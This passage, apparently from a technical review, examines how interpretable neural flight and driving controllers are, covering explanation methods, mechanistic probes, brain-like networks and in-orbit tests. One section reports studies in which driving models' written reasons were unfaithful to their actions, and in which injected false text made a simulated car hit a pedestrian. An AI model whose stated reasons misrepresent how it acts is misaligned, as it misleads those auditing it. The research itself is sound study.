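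Izzo and Öztürk also tested a design that recovers part of the lost reasoning. They trained networks to predict how much propellant the best flight from a given state would use, and derived the thrust from the rates at which the prediction changed with the state, which are the costates. The networks predicted the optimal propellant use to well within 1%, and an engineer can use them to estimate how each possible command would affect it. The way such a network reaches its prediction remains as obscure as before, but people can check and debate the quantity it predicts.

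### Consequences that come later

Five seconds into the 100 m flight, the craft is 87.5 m from the target and moving at 5 m/s. If it coasts for a second instead of continuing to thrust, and then flies as well as possible, it arrives after 20.49 s instead of 20 s. The reason to keep thrusting is that it saves about half a second, and somebody has to work out both flights to find that difference.

The Earth–Venus flight takes more than a year and includes long periods with the engine off. A command to coast today may be right because the same propellant will do more good in two months, but today's sensor readings don't show this directly. An engineer could look up the later burn in an uploaded trajectory, but with a G&CNet the engineer has to simulate the flight twice, once with the doubtful command overridden, and compare the propellant used. This method works for any controller and shows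 the consequences of a command, but it depends on the simulator and covers only one state at a time.

### Whether the goal explains the command

An obvious objection is that this argument overstates the importance of the weights. People explain each other's behaviour by goals, without knowing anything about the neurons involved. The designers of a G&CNet chose its goal and can write it down exactly, so "it fired the engine because that saves propellant" may be a sufficient explanation.

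The objection is sound when engineers have shown that the network is close to optimal in the region where it flies. They can then run the solver from the state in question, once with the network's command and once with an alternative, and report the difference in propellant. The comparison is essential because the goal of saving propellant could, by itself, justify coasting as well as thrusting. With the comparison, a near-optimal network's decisions may be easier to justify than those of a human pilot, who usually can't say how much propellant the alternative would have used.

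Explaining a command by the goal of minimum time fails when the network makes a mistake. If training has left the braking curve in the 100 m example one metre too close to the target, the craft starts braking half a metre late, overshoots by a metre, and needs at least 22 s for the flight instead of 20 s. During that half metre, the network is still accelerating the craft when the minimum-time solution is to brake. An investigator who relies on the goal to explain the command would therefore get its sign wrong.

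The training objective can also fail to explain what a network does outside the conditions that training covered. Izzo and colleagues report that in real flights with networks trained to save energy, a drone dived and overshot its target because the model of the drone had left out some turning forces. The goal of saving energy doesn't explain the dive. The engineers found the cause by comparing the predicted forces with the measured ones, and the drone flew better once the network received the difference as an extra input. They didn't have to read the network's weights, so some failures of an opaque network can be explained without interpreting the network itself. But they could find this cause because the fault lay in the model of the drone, where they could measure it.

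With reinforcement learning, the goal becomes less certain because a shaped reward may not match any clear principle of optimality. The only accurate description of the network's purpose is then that it maximises the reward, and engineers usually lack a solver to check whether it does. Even the teacher in imitation learning can miss the optimum, as the comet landing showed.

### Pointing at the inputs

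Explanation methods are meant to fill these gaps by tracing a command back to the inputs. Most come from image recognition. The 100 m controller is a useful test case for them because its true rule is known.

A saliency map scores each input by how strongly it affects the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes maps that disturb parts of the input, maps that use gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each input), and maps that use a network's attention weights. Take a smoothed version of the 100 m rule:

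u = −tanh(x + v|v|/2)

At 51 m and 10 m/s the command is 0.76. For small changes, it falls at a rate of 0.42 per metre closer to the target and 4.2 per extra metre per second. The relative importance these rates give to speed and position depends on the units. Speed scores ten times as high as position if distance is measured in metres, but the two scores are equal if it is measured in tens of metres. This problem doesn't arise with images, because pixels all have the same units, but a craft's state mixes positions, speeds, angles and masses.

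At 60 m, both gradients are below one ten-millionth, so the map makes position and speed look as if they hardly matter, although they are the controller's only inputs. This happens because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, and at 60 m such a change has almost no effect on the output.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the credit for an outcome among its contributors. The engineer chooses a reference state and replaces its values one at a time with those of the actual state, recording how much the command changes at each step. Because the order matters, the method averages over all orders. The table shows the credit for the exact 100 m rule's braking at 49 m and 10 m/s, measured against three reference states in which the rule would thrust. In each case the command changes from +1 to −1, which gives 2 units of credit to divide.

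| Reference state | Credit to position | Credit to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m away, at rest | 1 | 1 |
| 20 m away, at 5 m/s | 0 | 2 |
| 60 m away, at 10 m/s | 2 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, each for a different question. In practice, analysts average over many reference states, so the result depends on which flights those states come from. Replacing values can also produce combinations that never occur in flight and that the network was not trained on. The exact calculation also requires a lot of computation, because InnoCube's neural controller has 39 inputs, which give 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations of old and new values. Approximate methods avoid computing them all. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work that has nonetheless applied Shapley values to a robotic lever and to the emergency control of power grids.

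A counterfactual explanation instead gives a nearby state in which the command would have been different. At 49 m and 10 m/s, the controller would still have been thrusting if the craft had been just over a metre further out, or 0.11 m/s slower. Anyone can verify this by running the controller, which makes it the most dependable of these explanations. It locates the boundary between commands but doesn't explain why it is there. An engineer who knows about stopping distances can supply the reason here. With seven state variables and an intricate boundary, the nearest change may be a mixture of all seven from which nobody could infer a reason.

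### Checking whether an explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the controller produces its commands, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a standard measure of unfaithfulness, called infidelity. The analyst uses the scores that the explanation assigns to the inputs to predict how the output will change when the inputs change. Infidelity is the mean squared error of those predictions.

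At 51 m and 10 m/s, the exact 100 m rule has a gradient of zero, which predicts no change in the command whichever way the craft moves. If the analyst shifts the craft 2 m outwards or 2 m inwards with equal probability, the command stays the same half the time and changes by 2 the other half, so the infidelity is 2. Even the best possible score for position leaves an infidelity of 1, because no straight line fits a jump. The same test gives a perfect result at 60 m, but the explanation fails close to the boundary, where an engineer is most likely to want one.

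Early tests of saliency maps were discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, and some popular methods still produced much the same maps. For controllers, the best-known test concerns Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Researchers had read saliency maps as evidence that an agent aimed to dig a tunnel through the wall. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) recount how Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such readings in 2020 by altering the game, for instance by mirroring the wall. The readings often didn't hold up or couldn't be tested, and Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

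Researchers have since made the tests more systematic. One common procedure, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to disturb the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. On a craft, this has the same problem as Shapley values. An engineer can't remove the velocity from a state, only replace it with another value, and performance may drop only because the new state makes no physical sense.

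*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports such tests on six variants of a network that plans delivery routes by choosing the next stop. Disturbing the stop with the highest score changed the decision in 47–52% of steps. The effects were far larger in trained networks than in networks with random weights, so the explanations passed the check that some earlier methods had failed. But three scoring methods that were almost equally faithful by this measure emphasised different kinds of information. An engineer could therefore explain the same decision differently depending on which of the three they chose, and each explanation would pass the test. The task is also very different from flight control, because the network picks from a list of stops and does not regulate continuous thrust.

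Maier and colleagues argue that such tests can't settle whether an explanation is true when nobody knows the real mechanism. They cite a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor. Even with unlimited data, the methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console, which uses a close relative of that chip, in a form that works with gradient methods, so that researchers can compare an explanation with a known mechanism. Their own gradient study is so far qualitative.

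### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network compute, rather than how its outputs relate to its inputs. Researchers often begin with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activity of the neurons. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

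Thomas Bush and colleagues both read and altered a network's plans in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent had no built-in planning procedure. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers used probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a plan, which the agent refined before and during play. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, they could steer the agent along it. The agent's search resembled one that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

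In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the goal's position in a maze. Changing the activity in these channels only sometimes redirected the agent, because the network represented the goal redundantly in several places.

These results show that a trained controller can be at least partly readable, but they fall far short of explaining a G&CNet. The Sokoban network keeps the layout of the board in its layers, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan concerning each square. A G&CNet has no such layout, and since it learns from a solver's finished answers, it may not plan at all. Engineers could instead look for the costates that the solver uses. If a probe could read them from the hidden layers, and changing them there moved the switching boundary as the theory predicts, that would be evidence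 that the network had rebuilt part of the derivation, which was not in its training data.

### Models that write down their reasons

Some recent driving models produce a written explanation with each decision. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, generates at least one sentence about the scene, and outputs a path for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, generate a short reason before the path, for example that the car should move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side.

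A model's written reasons can help it drive without explaining what it does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model arrives at the action. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. Training often improved the path even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that much of the improvement did not come from the reasons.

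*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that gives written reasons, by disturbing its sensor data in eight ways across 1,996 driving clips. When the written reason changed, the path shifted by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the reason stayed the same. This association seems to support the written reasons as explanations, but a severe disturbance could change both the text and the path without one affecting the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, therefore calls for tests that intervene on the reasoning.

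In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models' written reasons affect their planned paths by replacing the text and leaving everything else unchanged. As a check, they fed each model its own text back, which made no difference to the path. They then gave Alpamayo 1.5 false reasons on an empty simulated street. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 m, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. These effects accumulated as the vehicle drove. After 5.9 s with a sentence about a car ahead, it was 20 m behind where it would otherwise have been. In Alpamayo-R1, the effects were three to five times weaker but still statistically significant.

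The text of a different model, ORION, agreed well with its driving, but the same test showed that the text influenced the path regardless of its meaning. A sentence that made ORION slow down had almost the same effect when its words were shuffled, and repeating the single word "depicts" slowed it even more.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures for the Alpamayo models are upper bounds. The models had learned from real roads, so the unfamiliar simulated images probably made them rely more on the text. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) instead used recordings of 349 real driving events. They compared the effect of each change in meaning with the effect of a paraphrase, to avoid counting reactions to wording alone.

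Rewriting Alpamayo-R1's decision to a contrary one moved its path by an average of 0.48 m more than a paraphrase did, or 15% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The figure was only 2% for substituting a decision from another scene and 3% for a standard sentence negating the decision. All three edits changed what the car was supposed to do, so the path should have responded to each if it followed the decision's meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 was more consistent, at 14–19%. However, blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and correctly following "move right" instead of "move left" may shift the path by only a metre or so.

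Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the path ended on the side that the model's own text named. It did in 59 of 121 scenes for Alpamayo-R1 and in 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than chance. These figures may understate how often the path matched the text. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that a car following its lane around a bend can appear from its coordinates alone to be changing lanes. A car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend may still end up on the right. When Yu and colleagues judged 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand in the context of the scene, they found a third of the reasons unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. The path matched 74 of the 100 reliable reasons.

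*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the text had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path, which stayed the same under reasons that contradicted one another. The test covered a single scene, so it shows that the text can be irrelevant but not how often it is. Across 13 models, path accuracy also had almost no correlation with the ability to answer questions about causes in the scene, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

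Alpamayo-R1's written reasons thus have some influence on its path, but nobody has shown that they are the main cause of what it does, and the camera input has far more influence. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between reasons and path. Nguyen and colleagues credit it for the stronger effects in Alpamayo 1.5, but also note that the newer model has a better language backbone and more training data. The studies also disagree on how R1 was trained. Manalu and colleagues say it had only supervised training, while Yu and colleagues say it also had reinforcement learning. The released weights may not have been trained by the published method.

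Foutter and colleagues try to train for faithfulness directly, using a second model to reward reasons that are consistent with the scene, with one another and with the resulting action. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still compute its action in a way those reasons don't describe.

The more strongly a driving model's written reasoning affects its actions, the more harm a false sentence in that reasoning can do. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text stating that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it had always stopped when the model used its own text. The same false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

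## Whether networks modelled on nervous systems are easier to understand

Some researchers hope to avoid these difficulties by building controllers that resemble nervous systems. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from one of the institutions involved, announced that a network with 19 control neurons had kept a car in its lane and was simple enough for people to understand.

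Whether a resemblance to biology makes a network easier to understand depends on what engineers borrow. They may borrow a principle, such as the rule a honeybee follows to land; a wiring pattern, such as how a worm's neurons connect; or a signalling method, such as the brief pulses, called spikes, that most nerve cells send one another. A principle explains what the network's commands are for, whereas wiring and spikes affect only how the network computes them.

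### Landing by optic flow

Optic flow is the apparent motion of a scene across an eye or a camera. When a drone descends over flat ground, the image of the ground expands. The rate of expansion, called the divergence, equals the descent speed w divided by the height h, so a camera can measure this ratio without measuring either quantity separately. Honeybees seem to land by keeping the apparent motion of the surface roughly constant. A similar rule for a drone fits on one line:

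w/h = k

In one of the landings that Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2023) report in *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, k, the target ratio of descent speed to height, was 0.5 per second. At a height of 2.5 m, the drone should therefore descend at 1.25 m/s. About 4.6 s later it is at 0.25 m and descending at 0.125 m/s, and it keeps slowing down until it touches the ground.

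An engineer can also predict from this rule where a landing will go wrong. Suppose the controller adds thrust in proportion to the difference between w/h and k. At a height of 2 m, an error of 0.1 m/s in the descent speed changes w/h by 0.05 per second. At 0.2 m the same error changes it by 0.5 per second, and the controller reacts ten times as strongly. Since the motors respond with a delay, the drone is likely to start oscillating near the ground, as it did in the flight tests. Reducing the gain during the descent might prevent this.

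The rule remains readable even when a network carries it out. *Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor* (2020) describes 20 real landings from 4 m with a controller of 35 spiking neurons, tuned by an evolutionary algorithm in simulation. The network received the error in divergence and produced a thrust setting. Because the input and the goal both have a plain meaning, a person can see whether a given thrust will reduce the error without understanding the 35 neurons.

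### Wiring taken from a worm

The 19-neuron network is a neural circuit policy (NCP), which takes only the general pattern of its wiring from the roundworm *C. elegans*. An earlier version, described in Lechner's *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), reused the circuit that makes the worm back away from a tap, with new settings, to park a small robot.

That pattern has four layers. Sensory neurons pass signals to interneurons, which pass them to command neurons, which drive the motor neurons. Most possible connections are absent. The command neurons also connect to one another, so signals can circulate among them and the network retains a memory of earlier inputs. The lane-keeping network has 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and a single motor neuron for steering (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024, *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*).

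NCPs use a type of neuron that Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*. Its activity x changes according to

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here f is the strength of the incoming signals, A is the level they push the neuron towards, and τ is the time constant of the activity's decay when no signals arrive. If f stays fixed, the activity x settles at fA/(1/τ + f), with a time constant of τ/(1 + τf). Suppose τ = 1 s and A = 1. With f = 1 per second, the neuron approaches 0.5 with a time constant of 0.5 s. With f = 4 per second, it approaches 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 s. A stronger signal therefore changes where the neuron settles and how quickly it gets there. The time constant is called liquid because it varies with the signal.

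Hasani and colleagues prove that x stays within fixed limits however large the inputs become. In this example, x stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't show what the neuron's activity means.

### What "auditable" meant

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) tested the lane-keeping network on a real car. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, reduced each camera picture to 32 numbers, or features. The 19 neurons turned these features into a steering command through 253 connections. The team trained both parts together on recordings of human driving.

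For comparison, the researchers trained a purely convolutional network and two larger recurrent networks, which also carry a memory from one moment to the next. The recurrent networks were a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a conventional continuous-time network (CT-RNN), each with 64 neurons. The LSTM was the best at predicting what human drivers had done in recordings, so a comparison on recorded data alone would have favoured it. But it drove badly when the researchers added disturbances to the camera images, while the NCP coped much better.

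The team used "auditable" to mean that people could inspect the network's activity and relate it to the driving. They recorded each neuron's activity and time constant during a drive, and made saliency maps of the camera images. Hasani says in the press release that the network attended to the kerbside and the horizon, and that people could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

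These recordings are a good starting point for an audit. If a neuron is active on every left-hand bend, an engineer can sensibly guess its role. To test that guess, the engineer would have to change the neuron's activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

Such tests are much easier on a small network. An engineer can switch off each of the 19 neurons, and then every pair, in 190 simulated drives. The same tests on the 96 hidden neurons of the G&CNet with 2,435 weights and biases would take 4,656 simulated flights.

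### Whether few neurons are enough

Counting neurons understates how complex an NCP is. The 19-neuron version that Farsang and colleagues trained had 444 connections and 1,833 parameters. Each connection has four parameters, whereas a connection in a G&CNet has one. When the researchers gave conventional neurons the same wiring pattern, they needed 64 neurons to reach a similar number of parameters (1,828), so the NCP has few neurons partly because each one can do more. It still has three quarters as many parameters as the G&CNet, whose behaviour nobody can work out from its weights.

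Most of the lane-keeping system also lies outside the 19 neurons. IST Austria puts the total at 75,000 trainable parameters. If each connection again has four parameters and each neuron three more, the control part has about 1,070 of them, and more than 98% are in the convolutional network that precedes it. An engineer might trace a left turn to the seventeenth of the 32 features and still not know what in the image that feature responds to. If the convolutional network mistakes a shadow for a kerb, the 19 neurons will act on the mistake even though they are working correctly. This objection would be weaker for a spacecraft controller that receives position and velocity from the navigation system, because engineers already know what those inputs mean.

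Memory also makes these networks harder to understand, even if every input is clear. When the input to the earlier neuron (τ = 1 s, A = 1) changes to f = 1, its activity 0.2 s later is 0.70 if it had settled under a strong signal, but 0.16 if it had received no signal. An engineer therefore needs to know the earlier inputs as well as the present one to explain a command. A G&CNet without memory, by contrast, always gives the same command in the same state. The neurons in a recurrent network also influence one another, and even very small systems with such interactions can be hard to follow. Edward Lorenz's simplified weather model has only three variables, all of which stay within limits, yet its long-term course is unpredictable in practice.

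Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) compared NCPs with five other compact networks in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. Two of the researchers, Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus, had helped to develop NCPs. For each neuron, the team trained a decision tree to predict its activity from physical quantities, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. A neuron is easier to describe if its tree has few paths. They also measured how exclusively each behaviour was linked to one neuron, since a behaviour spread over several neurons can be hard to interpret even in a small network.

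On a simulated running robot, the NCP had 3.9 paths per neuron on average, compared with at least 5.6 for every other network. One of its neurons was most active when a foot landed too early and the robot was in danger of tripping, so an operator could use it as a warning signal. In simulated driving, the NCP again had the closest link between behaviours and single neurons, but the GRU, a standard recurrent network, had slightly shorter descriptions (3.9 paths compared with 4.1).

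These results support the claim that NCPs are often more readable than other networks with a similar number of neurons, but they don't show that people understand NCPs well enough to find a fault. Wang and colleagues scored the descriptions with measures that an earlier study had linked to people's response times and satisfaction. Each description also covers a single moment, so it leaves out the effects of memory. For the NCP, they examined only the command neurons.

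### Liquid networks on drones

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, trained six types of network to fly a drone towards a target using only camera images. The networks learned from a human pilot's flights in a wood. In the tests, the drone started about 10 m from a red camping chair and had to come within 2 m and keep the chair in the centre of the picture for 10 s. The table gives the percentage of 40 flights that succeeded for the two liquid networks and for the LSTM, which did best of the other four in every setting. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces the liquid neuron's differential equation with an approximate solution that is faster to compute.

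| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio with other chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| NCP | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| CfC | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |

The CfC clearly coped best with new surroundings. In a separate test in the training wood, it also succeeded in nine out of ten flights from 20 m, while the LSTM failed every time. Chahine and colleagues describe this robustness as exclusive to liquid networks, but the table supports that only for the CfC, since on the lawn the NCP had 23 successes and the LSTM 25. Quach, Chahine and colleagues later trained liquid networks only in a simulated indoor scene and then flew them outdoors from one target to the next (*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*).

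Robust flight is a reason to use these networks, but it is not evidence that people can understand them. In Wang and colleagues' driving test, the CfC had 5.5 paths per neuron, the most of the six networks. The network that flew best may therefore have been one of the harder ones to describe, although the flying and driving tasks were different and the networks may have been wired differently.

The worm-like wiring may not be necessary for the robustness. Farsang and colleagues combined two types of neuron with two wiring patterns and tested the networks in a driving simulator, with 125 runs for each season. Networks of liquid neurons drove without a crash even when fully connected, and so did conventional neurons in the worm-like pattern. Only the fully connected network of conventional neurons left the road. Other biological patterns could be less readable than the worm's. ESA's *Olfactory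 system as a blueprint for novel neural architectures for spacecraft autonomy* (2023) proposes to borrow from the sense of smell for tasks that include optimal control. The features it lists include random projection, in which the connection strengths are random, so no single connection has a purpose that an engineer could identify.

### Controllers that signal in spikes

A spiking neuron sends either a spike or nothing at each step. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues use a model that keeps two running quantities, an input current I and a potential U:

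I(t) = a I(t−1) + incoming spikes × weights

U(t) = b U(t−1) + I(t)

The factors a and b, between 0 and 1, set how much remains from the previous step. When U exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires and U returns to zero. With b = 0.8, a threshold of 1 and a steady current of 0.3, the potential U rises through 0.30, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89 to 1.01, so the neuron fires every fifth step. With a current of 0.6, it fires every second step. Spike timing therefore encodes the signal's strength, so a reader can learn very little from a single spike.

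Paredes-Vallés and colleagues flew a 1 kg drone using a spiking network on Loihi, Intel's research chip for such networks. The input came from a downward-facing event camera, whose pixels register only changes in brightness. Four copies of a 7,200-neuron network each processed one corner of the image about 200 times a second. The system converted each copy's spikes into two numbers describing how that corner of the image was moving, and used these numbers to calculate the drone's motion relative to its height. A single table of weights then converted this motion, the drone's tilt and the desired motion into commands for thrust, tilt and rate of turn.

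The spiking part used at most 27 millionths of a joule per inference above the chip's idle consumption, about 3,000 times less than the same network on a small graphics processor. That processor isn't designed for spiking networks, so the difference would be smaller if it ran a conventional network. Spiking also reduced accuracy, and the version for Loihi had an error about 50% larger than the best conventional network's when estimating the motion of the image.

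The team also examined the network's activity during a fast flight and found that fewer than half of the neurons in each layer were active at any time. Activity in the first processing layer and the last layer rose and fell with the input, while activity in two layers in between depended more on their own recurrent connections. These findings show where the network is active, but not what any neuron contributes to the estimate.

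The table of weights was easier to diagnose. In real flight the drone often fell short of the desired sideways speed, and by more when that speed was higher. The researchers could explain this from the form of the controller, which was linear and could not keep increasing its command while an error persisted. A hand-tuned controller that could do this reached the desired speeds.

This system was partly readable because it separated vision from control. The motion estimate passed between the two parts has a physical meaning, and the team could compare it with motion-capture measurements, whereas the 32 features in the lane-keeping car had no assigned meaning. Engineers can also design spiking neurons to carry out a known method. *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2021) describes a spiking network that kept a drone aligned with a rotating horizon. According to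 Paredes-Vallés and colleagues, it combined a standard method for finding lines with a PD controller. An engineer therefore knows which calculation the network's spikes perform, although the spikes themselves are no easier to read.

Networks modelled on nervous systems could be harder to understand on spacecraft. Rudge, Dold and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* that present brain-like chips, including Loihi, don't meet all the requirements of space. They simulated a G&CNet on memristors, components that store each weight as an electrical conductance. The stored values drift over time and vary by 1–2% on average from one reading to the next, so engineers would no longer know the exact weights in use. ESA's *Biologically-inspired algorithms for continuous onboard learning* (2024) proposes networks that keep learning in flight. If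 engineers worked out an explanation of such a controller before launch, it could be out of date by the time the craft arrived.

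## How much neural controllers improve on conventional ones

Replacing an interpretable controller with an opaque one makes sense only if the opaque one is better in some way. It may let the craft use less time or propellant, point more accurately, or cope with larger disturbances. It may also need less computing or take less work to design. A neural controller can be better on one of these measures and worse on another, and any advantage depends partly on how much effort went into the conventional controller it is compared with.

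Whether a neural controller saves computation depends on what it replaces. A G&CNet needs far less computation than an optimisation solver, but a PD controller needs even less. InnoCube's network took about 38 milliseconds per command on the satellite's small processor, while the PD law needs only a few dozen arithmetic operations. The difference didn't matter in practice because the satellite needed only one command per second.

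Claims about design effort are harder to check. Researchers often report that a network trained in minutes or hours, but this computer time excludes the weeks people may spend building a simulator and adjusting a reward. None of the flight tests below compared how many hours engineers spent on each kind of controller.

### Pointing a satellite

The InnoCube flights of December 2025 provide the most detailed in-orbit comparison of neural and conventional controllers. The network's 39 inputs are mainly two successive readings, taken a second apart, of the orientation error, the rate of turn, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, together with the last command. Using two readings instead of one shows how the satellite is responding. The outputs are torques for the three reaction wheels.

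Djebko and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation. They measured sensor noise on a ground model in a vacuum chamber and added it to the simulator. The reward favoured any reduction in the orientation error and gave a large bonus for coming within about 1° of the target. It penalised turning faster than 10° per second and changing the command abruptly. An early version of the network turned the satellite to a target on 30 October 2025. The team then trained it further for a billion simulated steps to stay within tighter limits on the turn rate.

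In one series of tests, the satellite first turned to the target from wherever it was pointing, then made the same 120° turn six times. In the other, it made six different turns. The PD controller was also tested on both series. A manoeuvre counted as settled once the error had stayed below 1° about every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| | Network | PD controller |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated manoeuvres settled within 1° | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
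| Varied manoeuvres settled within 1° | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Settling time, repeated | 44–96 s | 66–74 s |
| Settling time, varied | 52–124 s | 78–134 s |

Judging by the settling times, which cover only the manoeuvres that settled, the network seems to have been more accurate but not clearly faster. Once settled, the satellite stayed within 1° under the network, while under the PD controller it sometimes drifted out again, reaching 2.6° in one of the repeated manoeuvres. The team had to relax the threshold to 1.8° for the repeated series and 2.0° for the varied one to count every PD manoeuvre as settled.

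The 1° threshold suited the network because its reward function targeted that accuracy. InnoCube's PD controller only had to point a reflector to within 17° of a ground station and keep the navigation antennas within about 90° of straight up. The designers tuned its gains by hand, with no particular emphasis on performance. Its largest errors were about the z-axis, where its gains are weakest, so retuning might have removed much of the difference, but nobody tried this in orbit. Djebko and colleagues present the PD results as a reference, not as a direct performance comparison.

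The PD controller also moved the satellite more smoothly. The network tended to give more aggressive commands, which did no harm in these tests but could be a problem on a craft with flexible panels or a camera that needs a steady platform. Both controllers' errors were calculated from the satellite's own estimate of its orientation, which it made by adding up gyroscope readings. If the gyroscope drifted, the satellite could have been pointing several degrees off target while its telemetry showed an error of less than 1°.

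The flights show that a network trained on the ground can point a real satellite to within 1° of its own estimate, but they don't show that a PD controller couldn't do the same.

### A robot inside the space station

Astrobee is a 30 cm cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. On 27 May 2025 a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory flew it with a learned controller for about seven minutes, a test that Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. The network took as input the robot's velocities and its errors in position and orientation, and it commanded a force and a torque. A move succeeded if the robot ended within 0.1 m and 20° of its target.

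*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training depended heavily on the order of the exercises. A network that faced the full range of targets from the start reached only 10% of them in simulation. The network used in flight started with a single target, progressed through 22 levels of difficulty, and reached 92%.

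On the station, the robot undocked, turned 20° each way, moved half a metre and returned to the dock. The first docking attempt failed when the position error exceeded a preset limit, and the software switched back to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot still. The team could not determine the cause but suspects an error in the robot's estimate of its location. An operator ordered a second attempt, which succeeded.

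Chapin and colleagues conclude that the network performed worse than the standard controller. The size of the difference in flight is uncertain because they give the errors as graphs and compare the flight with a simulated run of the standard controller. In flight, the network stopped short of the half-metre undocking target, though within tolerance. In a simulated undocking, it slightly overshot the target and let the robot rotate noticeably, while the standard controller kept the orientation almost constant.

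Stewart and colleagues argue that the advantage of learning is robustness, since a network can practise on hundreds of thousands of variations. They tested this in simulation by removing 7 kg from the 9 kg robot, and the paths of the network and the conventional controller changed by similar amounts. The network was a quick first demonstration, and further training might well improve it, but so far the conventional controller is more accurate and about as robust.

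### Racing against optimal control

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compared a learned network with two forms of model predictive control on a drone racing course. A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in the shortest possible time, and its rotors are often at full power, whereas pointing a satellite or nudging a robot away from its dock leaves plenty of thrust in reserve.

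One conventional controller, trajectory tracking, followed a minimum-time trajectory that took hours to compute beforehand. The other, contouring control, followed a path without a fixed timetable, so it could adjust its speed. All three controllers were based on the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in that model with some added disturbances, in a more realistic simulator, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the percentage of successful flights.

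| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s / 44% | 5.03 s / 76% | 5.14 s / 100% |
| Realistic simulator | none / 0% | 5.34 s / 20% | 5.26 s / 100% |
| Real drone | none / 0% | 5.54 s / 50% | 5.35 s / 85% |

In the simple model, the network was the slowest of the three but the only one that always finished. In the other two tests, it was the fastest and most reliable.

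The zeros for trajectory tracking overstate the network's advantage because they come from flights at the very limit of performance. In earlier work with a lower thrust limit, the same method completed every real flight, with a lap time of 6.12 s. Contouring control averaged 5.8 s after an expert tuned it for reliable flight. The network's lap time of 5.35 s is about 13% and 8% shorter than those of these more cautious controllers, respectively, but its success rate was 85% because it crashed or missed a gate in some flights.

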